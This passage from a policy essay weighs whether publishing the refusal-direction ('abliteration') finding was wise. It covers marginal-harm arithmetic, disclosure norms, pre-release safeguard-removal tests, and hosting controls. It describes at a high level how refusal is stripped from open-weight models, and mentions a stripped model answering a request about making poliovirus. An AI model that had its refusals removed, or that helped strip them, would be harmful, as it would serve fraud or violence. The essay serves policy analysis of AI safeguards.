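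The finding has probably led more people to remove refusal, although nobody has measured how many of them would otherwise have fine-tuned a model.

### Whether someone else would have found it

If another group would soon have published the same result, keeping it private would only have delayed its use. The paper's account of earlier work suggests that others were close. One group had already shown that removing certain small parts of a model could weaken its safety training while leaving it useful. A second had switched off selected neurons and so changed how often a model refused. A third had bypassed refusal by adding vectors to a model's activations while it ran.

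The team's history also suggests that other researchers could have found the refusal direction. Panickssery first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction in 2023. Arditi and Obeso began studying refusal in a mentoring program that she took part in, and the team published its preview the following April. None of the work required the resources of a large AI company. Someone else would probably have found the direction within a year or two, although this is a guess.

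If someone else had discovered abliteration, it would probably have been another researcher, not a hobbyist. People had been sharing models with refusal removed since 2023, but there is no record of any of them discovering the technique independently. Shevlane and Dafoe treat these two cases very differently. They accept that publishing a finding adds less risk if would-be attackers would have worked it out for themselves. But they think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will publish it, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

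To illustrate their reasoning, suppose ten groups each discover the same dangerous result. If each publishes because the others probably will, the result becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private. Each group is right that its own paper makes little difference, but the result would have stayed private if none of them had published.

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same rule to the argument that a paper adds little to what others have already published. This seems too strict, as it would exclude much of Arditi and colleagues' defense. The fine-tuning results were already public in 2024, and researchers could not have withdrawn them by agreement. Ignoring existing knowledge would mean counting the same danger again with every new paper. A series of papers that each make removing refusal slightly easier is still a reasonable concern, since together they can make it much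 easier.

The likelihood of independent discovery is relevant to how much harm this paper caused, because another paper might have caused the same harm a little later. But it is a poor basis for a general rule about what to publish.

### Total harm and marginal harm

Even if models with refusal removed are involved in serious harm, the published finding may have caused only a small part of it.

Suppose that 1,500 people with harmful aims use a stripped model each year, and that 1,000 of them would have done so even if nobody had found the refusal direction. Suppose also that each person has a 3% chance of causing a serious incident in a year using a stripped model, and a 2% chance using search engines, ordinary models and other sources.

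The total number of incidents involving a stripped model is 1,500 × 0.03 = 45. But 30 of these would have happened without any stripped models, because 1,500 × 0.02 = 30. That leaves 15 incidents caused by stripped models. The finding caused even fewer, since it added only 500 users:

$$(1{,}500 - 1{,}000) \times (0.03 - 0.02) = 5$$

A newspaper could truthfully connect all 45 incidents to models stripped of refusal, even though 40 of them would have happened without the finding. If 1,200 of the users had abliterated models, 36 of the incidents would involve abliteration. The finding would still account for only five of the 45, assuming abliterated models are no more helpful than fine-tuned ones.

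The marginal harm can also grow quickly. If an automated tool brought in another 500 users, the marginal harm would double to 10 incidents a year. If better models raised the 3% to 12% while the 2% stayed the same, the original 500 extra users would cause 50 incidents instead of five, even with the same method of removing refusal. But if another group would have published the finding a year later, only the first year's incidents would be attributable to the original paper.

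Nobody knows the real values, and the calculation fits some harms better than others. In abusive sexual role-play, the clearest documented misuse, the text itself may be the harm, so what a user could have found with a search engine matters less. But the service in the best-documented case might have used fine-tuned or base models, so even this case does not show that the refusal-direction finding caused additional harm.

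### Software flaws and released weights

Whether the finding does more to harm than to protect also depends on what defenders could do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that AI researchers often borrow arguments from computer security, where people who discover a flaw usually tell the software's maker, allow some time for a fix, and then publish.

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It called the gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them argued that a delay of several months was too long, because software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

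That schedule makes sense for software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete fix was for building owners to replace their master-key systems.

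Weaknesses in open-weight models are even harder to fix than those in the locks. A building's owner wants the lock to work and may pay to replace it. But someone who holds a copy of a model's weights may be the person its refusals are meant to restrain, and that person has no reason to install a safer version, so a developer can protect only the models it has not yet released.

Telling developers privately before publishing would therefore have achieved little for the 13 models in the study. It might have helped with later models if developers had used the time to build in a defense. But a delay of a few months would probably not have produced a good defense. Other researchers had a first one ready three months after the paper came out, and it later proved unreliable.

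The case for publishing is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because a developer who learns how prompt attacks suppress refusal can change a hosted model for every user at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a publication leads more people to work on solutions. This one clearly did, although the resulting defenses have so far done more for research than for released models. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI research, publication will help misuse more than it prevents it, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They limit this conclusion to effects on security and note that the wider benefits of open science can still justify publishing.

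### What researchers feared in 2023

AI safety researchers were already debating whether to publish interpretability work in 2023. Most of them feared that a better understanding of models would help companies build more powerful ones faster than it helped anyone make them safe, not that it would help people remove refusal. A common example was H3, a language-model design from December 2022 whose developers drew on Anthropic's research into how models recognize repeated patterns.

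Supporters of publication replied that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on making models more capable, so openness would help interpretability more. They also argued that interpretability tools improve when many people use and fix them. Some researchers suggested a compromise: authors would first show their riskiest work to a few trusted people. Others thought the choice of what to study mattered more, because research too dangerous to publish was often not worth doing.

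People arguing over whether to publish interpretability findings hardly discussed the removal of safeguards, and some of their advice would have made the refusal direction look safe to publish. One proposed rule was that interpretability research is less dangerous when it gives people a way to steer a model than when it only shows them how the model thinks. Another was that researchers should study something specific to safety, such as a model's values, so that people would be more likely to use the results for safety. Research on the refusal direction fit both rules, because it was specific to safety and gave people a way to steer a model.

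These rules relied on the people steering the model wanting it to be safe. That is a fair assumption when only the developer can access a model's internals, but not when anyone can download them.

The older worry that interpretability speeds up AI progress applies less to this finding, because abliteration adds no knowledge to a model. Debating that worry therefore could not settle whether this paper should have been published, or in what form.

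### Findings, code, tools and models

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers deciding what to publish can share an insight, detailed results, code, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and that each of these helps different people. The table shows how this applies to the removal of refusal.

| What someone shares | Who gains most in ability to remove refusal | Main protective use |
|---|---|---|
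| The finding | People who could write the software themselves | Explains the weakness and suggests defenses |
| Research code | Programmers who could adapt it | Lets other researchers check the result |
| An automated tool | People with little technical skill | Makes it quick to test a model's safeguards |
| A stripped model | People who can only run a model | Lets security staff imitate an attacker |

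This finding would have been hard to publish without revealing the method. Removing the direction stopped refusals, which was the evidence that refusal depended on it, so a skilled reader could have worked out the rest. Withholding the code would have slowed less skilled people, though probably not for long.

Lermen and colleagues had an easier choice about what to publish from their fine-tuning research. They kept their harmful example answers private, and anyone repeating the work would need such answers. Arditi and colleagues had nothing similar to withhold about the refusal-direction method.

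The case for sharing gets weaker further down the table. Other scientists need the finding and benefit from the code. An AI company testing its own safeguards has staff who can manage without a simple tool, although small research groups may find one useful. A model with refusal already removed contributes the least to understanding, and anyone who can run a model can use it immediately. Researchers who publish a finding do not control whether other people build the tool or share the model, but they can decide not to do so themselves.

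### The case for models without refusal

People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Schwartz, whose company tests AI models for safety, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. In the same WXXI News story, Hunter said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

The added benefit of a model with refusal removed, like the added harm, depends on the alternatives. SC Media reports that some security companies value these models for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. A company that could get what it needed by fine-tuning, or from a closed model with special permission, would gain less from abliteration.

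Privacy is one reason these alternatives may not be enough. ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, points out that users of a hosted model have to send their data to its provider and trust the provider with it. A security team may not want to share a description of its own weaknesses this way. The draft calls for trusted providers to offer both hosted and open-weight models. This supports having open weights, but does not by itself show that anyone should remove their refusals.

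Weidmann, who developed Heretic, is more concerned about power. He objects that a handful of AI companies decide what is acceptable for everyone else, and says this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

Some officials have shared part of this concern. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) held a public consultation on widely available model weights. According to CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), a speaker at the opening event described worries about competition and innovation if only a few companies control the most important models, and said that closed systems can also undermine security.

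Weidmann is right that refusal training gives developers influence over what their users can discuss, and that a company with the weights can run its own model without refusal. Users outside the company have no say in either. His argument is weaker as a case for removing every refusal. People can already run an open-weight model without relying on a hosting company, even with its safeguards in place. Removing the safeguards adds only answers to requests that the original model would have declined. Some of those requests are harmless questions that a better model would answer, and others are for help with fraud or violence.

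Models stripped of refusal also do not put ordinary people on an equal footing with the leading companies, whose best models are ahead of the open-weight ones. But as long as refusal is easy to remove, any policy that allows people to download capable models also allows them to strip those models.

### Controls before release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues against treating release as a choice between fully open and fully closed. It warns that existing rules are not equipped for models that developers can't recall. Once weights are public, later rules can limit where people get them but can't remove every copy, so the best opportunity for control is before release.

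Adam Hadley, who oversees the terrorism benchmark, proposes such a control in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's counterterrorism center. He wants any developer that plans to publish a leading model's weights to first try removing its safeguards and report the result. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer may need to restrict or cancel the release. He had not heard of any major open-weight release that came with such a test, and estimates that a competent team could determine within a few weeks whether a leading model's safeguards can be removed.

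The test would be cheap to run and would give the public information that developers do not currently report. But Hadley also believes that the safeguards of every open-weight model can probably be removed. If so, nearly every model would fail, and the decision to release one would depend almost entirely on how dangerous its abilities were. This is in tension with his view that the future of AI probably depends on open weights. The test would become more useful if defenses improved enough for some models to pass.

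Government reviews raise a similar issue. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the common objection that reviewing safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. One answer to the objection is to test the model with its refusals removed, since an attacker would use that version. Reviewers would then learn what the model can do, which removing refusal does not change much.

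The article illustrates the danger with an experiment by Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI. He told a stripped Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that it was willing, but a review would also need experts to judge whether the answer was correct.

An American executive order of June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies until August 1 to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release. According to Hadley, the framework is voluntary, and the order's classified tests cover advanced cyber abilities. The government's separate agreements with leading companies also cover biological and chemical weapons. Hadley wants separate tests for terrorism, because a model can help someone plan an attack without any of these specialist abilities.

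Companies also set their own rules. The law firm Akerman, summarizing a May 2026 investigation by the Financial Times, reports that Meta's policy is not to release a model that poses "catastrophic" risk without measures to reduce it. How much this protects people depends on the measures, since removing dangerous knowledge from the training data could still work after someone edits the weights, but refusal training probably would not. Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models.

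### Hosting and paid access

After release, control passes partly to the websites that distribute models and tools. NPR reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosts such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. It is unclear how this would apply to most stripped models, because abliterating a general-purpose model does not train it for any particular purpose, and a novelist and a fraudster might download the same file. The report acknowledges that it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public.

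GitHub, which hosts Heretic, allows code that people could misuse. Akerman quotes GitHub's explanation that such code has "educational value" and provides "a net benefit to the security community". This follows the usual reasoning in computer security that publishing an attack helps people repair the flaw. The reasoning is less convincing for a tool that removes refusal, because nobody can repair the models already in circulation.

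A host could instead remove stripped models and the tools for making them. This would mostly affect casual users, whom automated tools have helped most. It would not stop anyone who already had a copy, and the files could reappear elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he was already working to keep his tool available in case hosts take down abliterated models. Security researchers who use the same files for legitimate work would also lose their easiest source.

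Akerman expects policymakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom to reconsider whether to control the distribution of open-weight AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. Such controls could delay future releases or limit who receives them, but they would have much less effect on models that people have already copied across many countries.

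The startup Abliteration sells access to its modified version of GLM-5.3, which it runs on its own computers, and does not offer the altered weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). This gives the company more control over who uses the model than a download would, though it lacked robust identity checks at launch. According to SC Media, Yoon compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm.

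Hadley wants companies that run models for others to investigate customers who use stripped models on a large scale. This is a reasonable way to serve security teams while making misuse riskier, especially with the largest models, which few people can run at home. But he also warns that someone could offer a stripped version of a leading model from a country with permissive laws. A suspicious customer turned away by a careful provider can still find a careless provider or run a smaller stripped model privately.
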